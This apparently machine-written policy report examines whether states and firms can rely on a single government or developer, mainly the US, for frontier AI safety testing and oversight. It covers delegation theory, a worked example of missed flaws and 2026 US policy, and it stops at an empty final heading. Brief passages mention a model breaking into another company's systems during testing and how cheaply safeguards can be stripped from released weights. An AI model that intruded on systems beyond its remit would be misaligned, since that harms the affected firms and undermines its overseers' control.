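# Relying on one government or developer for AI safety oversight

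## What it means to leave AI safety oversight to someone else

AI safety oversight means testing an AI model, judging whether its risks are acceptable, and being able to stop or change its development or release. Very few governments can do all of this for the strongest models. The companies that build those models are mostly in the United States and China, and everyone else depends, to some degree, on checks done abroad. A guarantor is a government or firm that others depend on for these checks, and its clients are the states and firms that depend on it.

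Britain's dependence on outside technology suppliers has grown one contract at a time. The tax authority gave Amazon Web Services a ten-year, £473 million contract to manage tax data, and hospital trusts are moving patient records to American clouds, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). These contracts cover storage and computing, and AI models add a further dependence. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that banks and insurers increasingly rely on outside AI suppliers. In October 2026 the government's science advisers warned in a letter to the AI minister that the country could become a "high-value AI customer", according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

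Suppose a British hospital uses an American model to sort referrals, and a nearby bank uses the same model to flag fraud. The developer trained the model, tested it, decided it was fit for release, and can alter or withdraw it. The hospital can check whether the model sorts referrals well, but it has no practical way to find out whether the model would help somebody make a biological weapon or break into the hospital's own network. Safety oversight of advanced models deals largely with questions like these, and answering them takes access and skills that an ordinary customer lacks.

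### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable that exist at a given time. Californian law draws the line by the size of the training run, at more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used that line to pick out places that regulate AI without building the strongest of it. On outside estimates of computing power, none of their twenty, which run from Japan and the European Union to Kenya and Peru, had a home-grown developer above the line at the end of July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but smaller ones. (Google DeepMind began in London, but Google owns it.)

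Money explains much of this. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), American private investment in AI came to nearly $286 billion in 2025, and five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. South Korea, one of the better-placed challengers, had eight "notable" models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* predicts that barriers to entry will keep rising and that the market for frontier models will move towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

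Many governments would like another option. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national initiatives to build AI capabilities free of foreign control, according to an index that Lawfare cites. Chinese developers also offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A client that downloads one has full access to it, and no one can take the copy away. But the client must then test the model itself, which most clients cannot do, and the developer can no longer recall the model if it turns out to be flawed. So for an American ally that wants someone else to oversee AI safety, the realistic candidates are the United States government and a few American developers.

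### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight consists of access to the model, testing, judgment of acceptable risk, and the power to act. A different party can hold each of these, and a client can give one away while keeping the others.

Safety oversight starts with access to the model. A customer types requests and reads answers, while a serious tester may want the model before release, or a version with its safeguards switched off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for security specialists who use a model to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. The terms of access vary widely. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can demand access under published articles of law. An American executive order of June 2026 instead provides for voluntary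 previews, in which the government sees models above a classified threshold before anyone else. Independent evaluators have a weaker claim to access, since nobody has settled how much is enough. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining the phrase.

Testing takes several forms. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to see what they can get out of it. Human uplift testing measures how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, and controllability testing checks whether operators can stop or override it. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in the rules, guidance and draft laws of their twenty jurisdictions. Uplift testing appears in two of them and controllability testing in four. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and only thirty allow an independent third party to do the assessment (some offer a choice and are counted in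 both groups). So if a client does nothing, whoever built or deployed the system usually does the testing.

Someone must then decide how much risk is too much. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt (University of Surrey, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK*, 2026). Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. Whether a developer should release a model with that score depends on values and on what else is on the market, so further testing cannot settle it. Official documents rarely help. The great majority of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues studied name a test but do not specify the threshold, the benchmark or what counts as failure. In practice, the party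 that runs the test also decides what counts as a pass, and a client can hand over this decision without realising there was one to make.

Power to act is the ability to block a release, force a change or impose a penalty. The gap between testing and power to act is clearest in the AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to measure what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold. (Some have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which RUSI reads as a turn towards national security.) Eleven of the jurisdictions in the mapping have some kind of evaluation body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute runs some of the most extensive testing anywhere, but it has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies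 choose to submit, and cannot make a developer change one.

Europe's AI Office can have independent experts run tests on its behalf while keeping the judgment and the power to fine, whereas Britain does the testing and leaves the release decision to the developer. Japan has a partial solution through government purchasing. Its guideline for government buyers requires checks before release and again after a major model update, though only companies that sell to the government have to comply. The power to act can also belong to a government that has no obligations to the client. In June 2026, an American export directive led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and users outside the United States lost access to them.

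### Delegation and reliance

Delegation means handing a task to a guarantor by agreement, with some power to instruct it, check it or take the task back. The AI Office delegates when it appoints an outside expert to test a model, because it can set the question, read the answer and appoint someone else next time. Reliance means depending on a guarantor's oversight, with or without an agreement. Nearly all the dependence in the British example is reliance. The hospital may have a contract with its supplier that covers price and uptime, but a contract to supply a service does not by itself give the buyer any say in how the developer tests for weapons risks.

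A signed agreement is therefore weak evidence that oversight has been delegated. Rwanda and Anthropic have signed a three-year memorandum that brings AI into health, education and public services. Anthropic lists support for the country's plan to eliminate cervical cancer among the aims. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's technology ministry (MINICT), describes a framework for technical support, training and deployment, which are terms of supply. Such an agreement would delegate oversight to the extent that it let the government see test results, ask for further tests, or refuse a new version on safety grounds.

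Special access to a model can also be mistaken for oversight of it. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* reports that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre obtained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. An agency with such access can use the model to look for weaknesses in the country's networks, but that doesn't give it a right to judge whether the developer should have released the model.

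Most clients have no agreement. South Africa is the extreme case in the mapping. Schwab and colleagues found no law, guidance or strategy there that met their test for governing general-purpose AI, and the government had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026. South Africans are still exposed to the harms these models make possible, because an attacker with a capable model can reach a bank in Johannesburg as easily as one in London. They rely on overseers in Washington and San Francisco whom they did not choose and cannot dismiss.

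The British debate tends to conflate two kinds of dependence. A client may worry about losing access to a model or about whether anyone has checked it properly, and remedies for the first problem do little for the second. The Surrey paper, for instance, recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. That might well secure a country's supply of a model, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone had tested the model well.

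### Who relies on whom

When one state relies on another for oversight, diplomacy matters as much as technology. Britain has an old alliance with the United States and much else to bargain over, which ought to give it more standing than an ordinary customer, but members of Parliament are less sure of this than they were. In July 2026 the Commons science committee cited American limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" (quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*).

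A state can also rely directly on a developer. Rwanda does this for services, and Britain's institute does it for the models it tests, since companies could legally stop submitting them. The relationship is odd because governments are used to licensing and taxing the companies they oversee, but here the government can do neither and has to rely on persuasion and the appeal of its market.

Firms that rely on developers are by far the most numerous clients and individually the weakest. Haefner (2026), in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, complains that too many executives choose models without asking who ultimately controls them. The chief executive of a security company, writing in TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, points to how OpenAI responded after one of its models broke into another company's systems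 during testing. OpenAI paused its largest training run and added safeguards, deciding for itself when to act and what the incident required. He sells security products and so has a reason to stress the danger, but his description fits the mapping's findings about self-assessment.

A bank that relies on an American developer also relies on the government that can give that developer orders, even if the bank has never dealt with Washington. Resellers make this dependence hard to see. IPPR's *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* looked at £19.2 billion of British public spending with the 150 largest suppliers. Companies with British headquarters took 42 per cent of it, but 43 per cent of that share went to resellers of products often made in the United States. These figures cover technology in general, but a ministry that buys AI through a local contractor could easily be wrong about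 who its guarantor is.

### Four questions for any guarantor

When a client relies on a guarantor for safety, four questions matter: can the guarantor do the job, does it want to, can the client check on it, and can the client leave? These questions apply equally to a body that tests AI models, an authority that certifies aircraft and a state that promises nuclear protection.

A guarantor's ability depends on its staff and money, which can't be judged from its legal mandate, and on the quality of its tests. RUSI notes that developers concede that many of their evaluations are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and that scores change with the software wrapped around the model. Even the best guarantor in the world can miss things.

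A guarantor's willingness is harder to judge, because it mostly oversees models for its own reasons. An American institute with a national-security mandate will probably check carefully whether a model helps hostile hackers, which suits Britain too. It has much less reason to check whether a model gives sound advice to a nurse in Kigali. A guarantor may also find other countries' dependence useful. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has warned that the United States could use its control over access as leverage. Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access* relays his remarks, which he made to the Financial Times.

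Clients need information to check a guarantor's work, and little of it is shared. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. A client with its own testing institute is better off, at least for the models it can access. Other clients have to judge a guarantor by its reputation and by whatever it chooses to publish.

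A client can leave only if it has an alternative and can afford to switch, and clients often do not know what switching would cost. The chair of the Commons science committee told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by The Straits Times, that Amazon and Microsoft supply as much as 80% of the cloud services the British government buys, but that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence". Ministers ordered an urgent estimate of how losing new American models would affect the economy only after the June withdrawal, Fakti reports. Even a client that could afford to leave would only stop being a customer. It could cancel every contract and still face attackers who use the same models, and the same guarantor would still decide whether those models were safe to release.

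## When reliance on a guarantor holds, in theory

A client that can neither run safety tests itself nor leave the arrangement has to hope that its guarantor works carefully and keeps its promises. Political scientists and economists studied this kind of dependence long before frontier AI models existed, mostly by looking at alliances, international organisations and public goods. Their results imply fairly exact conditions for safe reliance, most of which depend on what the client could do if the guarantor let it down.

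### Handing over a task and taking it back

Principal–agent theory describes what happens when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). It comes from economics and the study of domestic politics, and Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied it to international organisations such as the World Bank and the UN in *Delegation under anarchy*. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal must be able both to make and to revoke. For example, if the US Congress lets the president design environmental regulations and can later withdraw that permission, it is the president's principal for that task. Its power to remove a president by impeachment is not enough on its own to make it the principal.

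Agents sometimes act against their principals' wishes, which Hawkins and colleagues call "slack". They divide it into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where the agent bends the policy towards its own preferences. A testing institute would be shirking if it reran last year's tests on this year's model. It would be guilty of slippage if it tested thoroughly for attacks on its own country's military networks but skipped the software that foreign hospitals use. Principals limit slack by choosing agents carefully, monitoring them and punishing those that misbehave. All of this costs money, and even an honest agent has to be supervised.

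A principal can keep control without dictating methods. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little real autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results. A client could likewise let a tester design its own experiments and still keep control through the budget and the right to appoint someone else.

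Hawkins and colleagues find that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within one. But their evidence concerns organisations that states created and can jointly instruct, and most clients of AI oversight have no such organisation. Britain did not give the American testing institute its mandate and cannot withdraw it. In principal–agent terms, Britain is a third party, which may lobby the American government or approach the institute directly but cannot dismiss anyone. Some economists count anyone who affects an agent's incentives as a principal, which would include a large enough customer. Hawkins and colleagues reject that definition because almost every relationship would meet it. Their stricter definition is useful here because a government that spends a lot on American software can easily mistake its influence for authority.

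### Abandonment, entrapment and the price of protection

A client with no authority over its guarantor is in much the same position as the weaker member of an alliance. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described allies as fearing both abandonment, in which an ally breaks its promise to help, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict they would rather avoid. (Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum.) It is hard to reduce both fears at once, because a firm commitment gives the ally less reason to leave but may make it more intransigent once it is sure of support. Such a commitment also tends to close off other alliances.

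For a client of AI oversight, abandonment could mean that the guarantor stops sharing test results or cuts off a model. Snyder uses the word strictly, to mean breaking a specific obligation. In that sense, the foreign customers who lost two Anthropic models in June 2026 were abandoned only if someone had promised them continued access. They had counted on access either way, so the looser sense is more useful here. Entrapment is less obvious, but a client might have to copy the guarantor's export controls, or side with it in a quarrel with China, to keep its place in the queue for new models.

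Snyder also explains why a guarantor might like its promises vague. A weak or ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, because it can threaten to stay out of a fight. Dependence is lopsided too. The European members of NATO depended directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. Snyder thought that the dilemma was milder in a world of two superpowers, where alignments are rigid, than among the shifting alliances of 1904–1914. That might comfort a client today, as long as the guarantor still cares about keeping it out of the rival camp. (How often states honour their alliances in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

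Clients accept these risks because they get something in return. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, describes relations between strong and weak states as a bargain, in which the dominant state provides order and the subordinate states comply with some of its commands and treat them as legitimate. The bargain can cover a few matters or many. Lake found in earlier work that subordinate states also spend significantly less on defence, relative to the size of their economies, than other states do. The dominant state can sometimes fail to protect its clients, and may avoid a completely binding promise so that they don't become reckless. But it must protect enough of them for clients to believe that, on average, they gain, or they will withdraw their consent.

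Lake's argument about costs fits AI testing well. A state that wants to protect distant allies has to pay for ships, aircraft and bases, but once it protects one country in a region, protecting the next costs much less. Testing frontier models also has high fixed costs, such as specialist staff, secure computing and access to the developers, but sharing the results with each additional country costs little. So one guarantor can offer terms that no small client could match alone. It also has an incentive to sign up as many clients as possible, and Lake shows how it can pressure reluctant ones. In the early Cold War, the United States required countries that took its military aid to grant bases and operating rights, and it used the prospect of German rearmament to extend its authority over Germany's neighbours.

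A client has more freedom if it can rely on other guarantors. Lake measures American control over a state's security partly by counting that state's alliances with countries that are not American allies, and he infers less control when there are more of them. Agreements with several testing institutes could similarly make a client less dependent on any one provider of AI oversight. It also matters who inside the client state makes the bargain. Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes a dominant state supporting an allied group within the client country, and that group adopts the policies the dominant state prefers. A ministry that values its special access to American models might therefore defend an arrangement that leaves the country's hospitals poorly protected, and a new government might cancel it.

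### What one provider can supply

Economies of scale favour a single guarantor only for services that one party can provide for everybody. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) sorts public goods by how individual contributions combine. In the standard case, the amount available to everyone is the sum of all contributions. For a best-shot good it is the largest contribution, and for a weakest-link good it is the smallest, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link.

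Testing one model resembles a best-shot good. Suppose five institutes test the same model, and the best of them finds 90 flaws while each of the others finds only some of the same 90. Anyone who reads the best report learns everything the five institutes found, so the other four have wasted their money. This is the soundest theoretical reason for relying on one strong tester. It depends on the tester publishing its findings or at least sharing them with its clients.

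Reliance on a guarantor also assumes that somebody pays for enough testing. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary provision falls further short of the efficient level for best-shot goods than for ordinary public goods. A guarantor that pays for its own tests will tend to stop when the next one isn't worth the cost to it, even if that test would be worth a great deal to thirty other countries. Those countries have a strong incentive to wait for the guarantor to act. A client that wants more testing than its guarantor would do anyway should expect to help pay for it.

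Containing a model that many people have copied resembles a weakest-link good. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone who holds a model's weights (its trained parameters) can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. If 99 holders keep the model locked down and one removes the safeguards and shares the result, an attacker will use that copy. Even if the guarantor spends ten times as much on its own security, it will do little to stop the attacker.

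Hirshleifer found that people are better at voluntarily providing weakest-link goods than ordinary public goods. In a correction to the same article, Hirshleifer (1985) explained why, using the case of two people. Neither gains from contributing more than the other, so both settle at the highest level that the less willing one would choose. That level can be quite high if both want protection. But a criminal group with a copy of a dangerous model may want no containment at all, and the minimum contribution is then zero whatever everyone else does.

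A single guarantor can do the most before copies of a model spread, while it can still secure the weights or block their release. It has no authority over a developer in another country who publishes a similar model. To protect against that, clients need an agreement that covers the other country, or defences that still work when dangerous models are in circulation.

Real cases don't fit a maximum or a minimum exactly. One badly secured copy does no harm if no attacker finds it, and a weaker institute may well catch flaws that the best one missed, because testers differ in what they overlook. This difference among testers matters a lot to a client deciding whether to pay for tests of its own.

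### A worked example

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a set of new models contains 1,000 dangerous flaws. The guarantor's tests miss 10% of them. For some of the models, which contain 20% of the flaws, the guarantor also withholds its findings, perhaps for national security reasons.

A client that relies only on the guarantor learns nothing about the 200 flaws in the withheld models. The other models contain 800 flaws, of which the guarantor misses 80 and reports 720. The client therefore misses 280 of the 1,000, or 28%. (Adding 10% and 20% would give 30%, but that counts twice the 20 flaws that the guarantor missed in models it also kept quiet about.)

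Now suppose the client pays for a second tester, which has its own access to every model and misses 30% of flaws. It is three times as likely as the guarantor to overlook a flaw in a model they both examine, but it can also examine the withheld models and catch some of the flaws the guarantor overlooked. If its mistakes are independent of the guarantor's, it misses 30% of the 280 flaws that remained, which leaves 84, or 8.4% of the total.

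Finally, suppose the guarantor controls the second tester's access, as it might if its government can give orders to the developer. The guarantor shuts the tester out of the models it is keeping quiet about, so those 200 flaws stay hidden. The tester can still look for the 80 flaws that the guarantor missed elsewhere, but misses 24 of them. The client therefore misses 224 flaws, or 22.4%. More than two-thirds of the second tester's benefit is lost, although the tester is as skilled as before.

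Better tests would do little to fix this. If the guarantor's tests found every flaw but it withheld a fifth of its findings, a client that relied on it alone would miss 20% of the flaws. That is more than twice as many as the client would miss with an imperfect guarantor and a mediocre second tester that had its own access.

The assumption that the two testers make independent mistakes is generous. They may use the same published benchmarks, hire from the same few laboratories and have the same ideas about what an attacker would try. If their mistakes are independent, 3% of all flaws (10% of 30%) get past both testers. In the worst case, the second tester misses everything that the guarantor misses, and that share rises to 10%. The client then misses 14% of flaws if the second tester has its own access, and 28% if the guarantor controls access, in which case the second tester adds nothing.

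| What the client has | Missed, with independent mistakes | Missed, if the second tester shares all the guarantor's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor only | 28% | 28% |
| Guarantor and a second tester with its own access | 8.4% | 14% |
| Guarantor and a second tester whose access it controls | 22.4% | 28% |

A client should therefore want a second tester that works differently from the guarantor, even if it is somewhat less skilled on average. If the second tester still missed 30% of flaws overall but caught every flaw the guarantor overlooked, the client with independent access would miss only 6%.

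The example also assumes that the withheld flaws are no worse than the others. In practice, a guarantor might withhold the flaws that its intelligence services want to exploit. The withheld 20% of flaws could then account for much more than 20% of the danger. Even when a client knows about a flaw, the developer has to fix it.

### When a guarantor keeps its word

The 20% was an assumption. Whether a real guarantor would withhold findings depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so. Game theorists usually study this trade-off with repeated games. Suppose that a guarantor has promised to share its findings and can make a one-time gain of *G* by breaking the promise. As long as it keeps the promise, the client cooperates, which is worth *v* to the guarantor in every period. If the guarantor breaks the promise, the client stops cooperating for good.

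The guarantor also cares less about the future than about the present. Call the weight it gives to the next period δ, a number between 0 and 1. The weight is lower if the guarantor is impatient or thinks the relationship may end soon anyway. Breaking the promise costs it δ*v* next period, δ²*v* in the period after, and so on, and these losses add up to δ*v*/(1−δ). It keeps the promise when

*G* ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × *v*.

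If δ is 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so a client whose cooperation is worth 10 a year can rely on the guarantor's promise as long as breaking it would gain the guarantor no more than 90. If δ falls to 0.5, perhaps because an election is near and the next government may not care, the multiplier is only 1, and the guarantor has reason to break the promise for any gain above 10.

The client's leverage depends on *v*, the value of its cooperation to the guarantor. If the guarantor finds other markets and partners and *v* falls from 10 to 2, the largest gain it would forgo to keep its promise falls from 90 to 18. This can happen even if the guarantor has not changed its mind about anything.

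A decline in the client's value weakens the guarantor's promise as soon as both sides can foresee it. Suppose the client's cooperation is still worth 10 today but will lose a fifth of its value each year. With δ at 0.9, the future losses now add up to about 26, so the promise is already much weaker than it was, even though the client is as useful as ever this year. A client that expects to lose leverage should therefore negotiate soon and ask for things it can keep, such as trained staff and copies of test methods.

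The formula assumes that the client notices a broken promise and carries out its threat. If the client detects only half of all breaches, the largest gain it can deter falls by half, from 90 to 45 in the first example. And *v* includes only cooperation that the client could withdraw. A health service that would collapse without American software may be worth billions to its suppliers, but it has little leverage over them because it can't stop buying.

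### Reassuring an adversary

The repeated game breaks down when the guarantor becomes so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest study this extreme case. Some people believe that the first country to build AI better than humans at most intellectual work would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every important dispute indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that America's adversaries might believe in it and start a war to stop the United States from gaining it. They ask how the United States could convince those adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

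The model has two states. State A is building powerful AI, and State B can start a preventive war in which each side would lose *c*. If B waits, A gains an advantage it can use to dominate B, and B would then lose *V_B*, which is larger than *c*. An aggressive A would gain *V_D* from domination, while a restrained A would gain nothing. B does not know which type A is. Before B decides, A can signal restraint at a cost of *m*, which can take four forms.

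In tying hands, A incurs a penalty only if it later breaks its word. A public pledge works this way, because breaking it damages A's reputation. Even an aggressive A keeps its promise if the penalty is large enough (*V_D* ≤ *m*), so the pledge can work without revealing A's character. But the damage to A's reputation is probably too small a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish only a state that still has to deal with them.

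Sunk costs are costs that A incurs now and never recovers. In a crisis they can show that a state is serious, as when it mobilises troops. They can't show that A is restrained, because an aggressive A has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, so it will accept at least as high a cost to look harmless. A cost high enough to deter an aggressive A from sending the signal would also lead a restrained A to prefer war. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due in the future whatever A does, and they fail for the same reason.

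Reducible costs are payments that A makes up front and can recover through good behaviour. For instance, the United States could place assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked. As with tying hands, the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gains from domination (*V_D* ≤ *m*). Here, though, the penalty is material, so it doesn't rely on angry voters.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that apply to all of this. The power-shift problem is that a signal sent today has to restrain a much more powerful state tomorrow. If AI makes the United States enormously rich, it may be able to afford to lose a deposit that looks huge now. The type-shift problem is that A's intentions may change, through an election or because power changes the people who hold it. If a restrained A turns aggressive with probability *p*, B's expected loss from waiting is *p* × *V_B*, and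 B refrains from war only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*. If B would lose 5 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate at most a 5% chance that A turns aggressive.

They also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act impossible. A could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or systems that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. An adversary would have to verify the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. AI that designed no weapons might still make discoveries that others could turn into weapons, and a well-behaved system might help build a successor without the same limits.

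For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, including sustained diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. Congress could also require earlier and wider notice of covert action, which presidents can now limit to a few senior members in extraordinary circumstances. More speculatively, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them after an American attack. Weapons could unlock only in response to aggression, or key American systems could shut down automatically if the United States struck first. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. They are more hopeful about cases in which adversaries are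 unsure what AI will make possible, since partial reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

### From adversaries to allies

An ally has more modest worries than a rival. It wants the guarantor to keep testing, share its findings and not use access as a bargaining chip. The guarantor gains far less by breaking such promises than it would by dominating a rival, so a realistic penalty might be enough to deter it. Voters and legislators may also care more about a betrayed ally than about a betrayed enemy. There is some precedent for the United States accepting limits of this kind to win cooperation. Lake describes the multilateral coalition that it assembled for the 1991 Gulf War as a way to constrain itself.

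Sunk costs may work better with allies than Patell and Guest find they do with adversaries. Suppose the United States paid for a permanent testing laboratory in London. A guarantor that was indifferent to Britain would gain little from British trust and probably wouldn't pay, so the payment would be evidence that the United States was not indifferent. It would be much weaker evidence against a plan to make Britain dependent and exploit that dependence later, because a guarantor with such a plan would gladly pay too.

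Foreclosure guarantees, which use technical limits to stop a government from doing a particular thing, are less useful to allies than to adversaries. An adversary wants the United States to refrain from something, while an ally mostly wants it to keep making an effort, such as testing models carefully, which technical limits can't compel. They could help protect a client from coercion by the guarantor. If the client held a working copy of a model in its own data centre, the guarantor could not easily switch it off. But somebody would have to secure each extra copy, which makes the weakest-link problem worse. American chips on a client's territory would give the client leverage without giving it the model, if it was willing to seize the chips.

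An ally also has less to threaten with. In Patell and Guest's model, State A reassures State B because B could otherwise start a war. A disappointed ally can buy elsewhere, stop sharing intelligence or complain. If none of this would hurt the guarantor much, it has little reason to reassure the ally. The power-shift problem therefore affects allies mainly through the repeated game, because their cooperation becomes less valuable to the guarantor as it grows stronger.

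The type-shift problem applies fully to allies. *Don't Give Up on Global Order*, an essay from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, calls for restoring the order built on American-led alliances, but reports a growing consensus among Americans that this order is already dead. An ally that signed an agreement with one administration could easily find that a later one saw no point in it.

Patell and Guest's condition for avoiding war can be adapted to this situation. Let *c* be the cost to a client of building its own testing capacity, *L* the loss that this capacity would prevent if the guarantor failed, and *p* the probability of that failure. The client should rely on the guarantor alone only if *p* ≤ *c*/*L*. If its own institute would cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50, the client should accept no more than a 2% chance of failure over the life of the institute. An ally would be taking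 a risk by assuming that the chance of the US government changing its mind over about ten years was that low.

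## The United States government as reviewer, and the June 2026 order

American policy on reviewing AI models changed several times in 2026. Between May and October, the government signed new testing agreements, set up a scheme for early access to the strongest models, forced two of them offline worldwide, let them return, and then endorsed what the president called corporate "self-policing". Congress had passed no law for reviewing AI models, so officials used memoranda, an executive order and export rules designed for other purposes.

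### The testing centre

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration set it up, and it announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called these "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

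CAISI has good access to developers' models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every request, testers learn how well it refuses but little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

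Developers take part voluntarily. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one of the aims, and CAISI has no power to hold back a model that does badly. The results go to the developer and to American agencies. CAISI has published some evaluations, including one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but in its May announcement it did not promise to publish findings on American models or share them with another government. It did say that officials should gain a clear view of "the state of international AI competition." A foreign client could learn a lot from CAISI, but CAISI has no obligation to share what it finds.

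The centre is also exposed to political pressure. Axios reports that officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days as director, and that Chris Fall replaced him. An ally that depends on good relations with the centre's leadership could lose them within a week.

### Early access under the executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give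 the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. RUSI calls this a "preview of the preview". The length was contentious. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

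The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was mediocre at finding software flaws but gave real help with a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. Because the tests are classified, a client can't find out where the threshold is.

Hardly anything in the order binds a developer. It rules out a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, and nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does tell agencies to help certain outsiders get security tools and, where appropriate, covered models. It names only domestic recipients, which are state and local authorities and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

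Foreigners could still benefit indirectly. The order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate patches. A hospital in Leeds that runs the same software as one in Ohio can install the same patch. But American officials decide which flaws to deal with first, and they know about unpatched flaws before the hospital in Leeds does.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

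On 29 September 2026, executives of six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump told the executive branch that day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the one-page document's four commitments. Each company will run internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as help with chemical weapons or attempts to hack other systems. An internal team will make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor will assess them, and an independent board committee will oversee the process and receive the reports.

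An outside auditor would improve on self-assessment, but nothing requires a signatory to appoint a demanding one, and the audit reports go to the company's own board. The Accord leaves legislation for later. It protects foreign customers only to the extent that it makes the company better run, which helps them if the company sells the same model at home and abroad. State law may protect them more. Crowell & Moring point to new Californian rules for validating AI auditors and to safety audits in Illinois, while Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that addresses many of the same issues as the Accord.

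Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is supposed to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The president's list of groups to consult includes consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, but not foreign governments.

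Crowell & Moring read the Accord as a turn away from the June order, because under the Accord companies arrange their own checks instead of letting officials examine the models. Both are voluntary, so a client can learn little from either about what the US government would do if it decided that a model on the market was dangerous. The only real evidence comes from June, when the government did decide that about a model.

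### Eighteen days in June

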